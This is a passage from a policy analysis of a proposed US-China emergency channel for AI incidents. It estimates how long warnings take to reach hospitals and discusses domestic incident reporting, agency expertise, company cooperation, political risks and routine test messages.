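The March 4 date for sending the message is optimistic. The estimates below compare an improvised response with one where the companies, officials and hospitals have agreed on procedures in advance.

| Step | Improvised | Prepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies and hospitals in A report to their government | 2 days | Half a day |
| Officials in A decide what to release | 4 days | Half a day |
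| B's staff test the artifacts | 1 day | 1 day |
| B passes them to hospitals and cloud companies | 2 days | 2 days |
| Hospitals act | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total from March 3 | 11 days, until March 14 | 6 days, until March 9 |

The improvised response reaches B's hospitals a day after the attacks, while the prepared one arrives four days before them. All of the time is saved in A, before it sends anything. Deciding in advance what officials may release without asking anyone saves the most time. They could immediately send patches that are already public and addresses that hospitals found in their own records, but would need approval for account details and anything from an intelligence agency.

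A government's warning depends on companies reporting incidents to it first. Karson and Koh consider both countries' systems for reporting AI incidents underdeveloped, and warn that a government that knows little about incidents at home could confuse the other side. If the AI company in A hid the theft from its own government, A would send a message with no weights field and might describe the model as an ordinary commercial one. B could then find the stolen weights on its own servers and conclude that A had lied. CAISI has agreements with major American laboratories to test models before release. These give it contacts at the laboratories, but the agreements alone do not ensure that a company will report a theft. Karson and Koh still recommend starting before domestic reporting is mature, since the channel would take time to establish.

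Both governments also need technical staff with authority to act. Diplomats can deliver a file of addresses but can't tell whether blocking them would cut hospitals off from a legitimate service. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration could provide some of this expertise, and CNCERT, China's emergency response team, has handled American complaints since at least 2013. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process." It adds that this is harder in Washington because the people in charge change with each administration.

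Finally, companies must be willing to act on what they receive. Before closing a paying customer's account at a foreign government's request, a cloud company in B will want its own government to take responsibility. B's response team would therefore have to test the entry, adopt it as its own and send the company an order or a request. Until then, the company could watch the account without closing it.

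The hosts must also keep the channel out of other disputes. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the agencies run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft the restrictions. Beijing could therefore suspend the channel in protest whichever of the two agencies hosted it. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to believe they benefit, but the governments would rarely see a benefit from a channel used only for emergencies.

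Routine messages could also test whether warnings reach anyone. Once a month, A could send B the address of a harmless server it had set up and ask B to have its hospitals block it. After two days, B could count how many had done so. If only 30 out of 100 had, B would know that its main problem was getting the entries to its hospitals. B would not have to share the figure with A.
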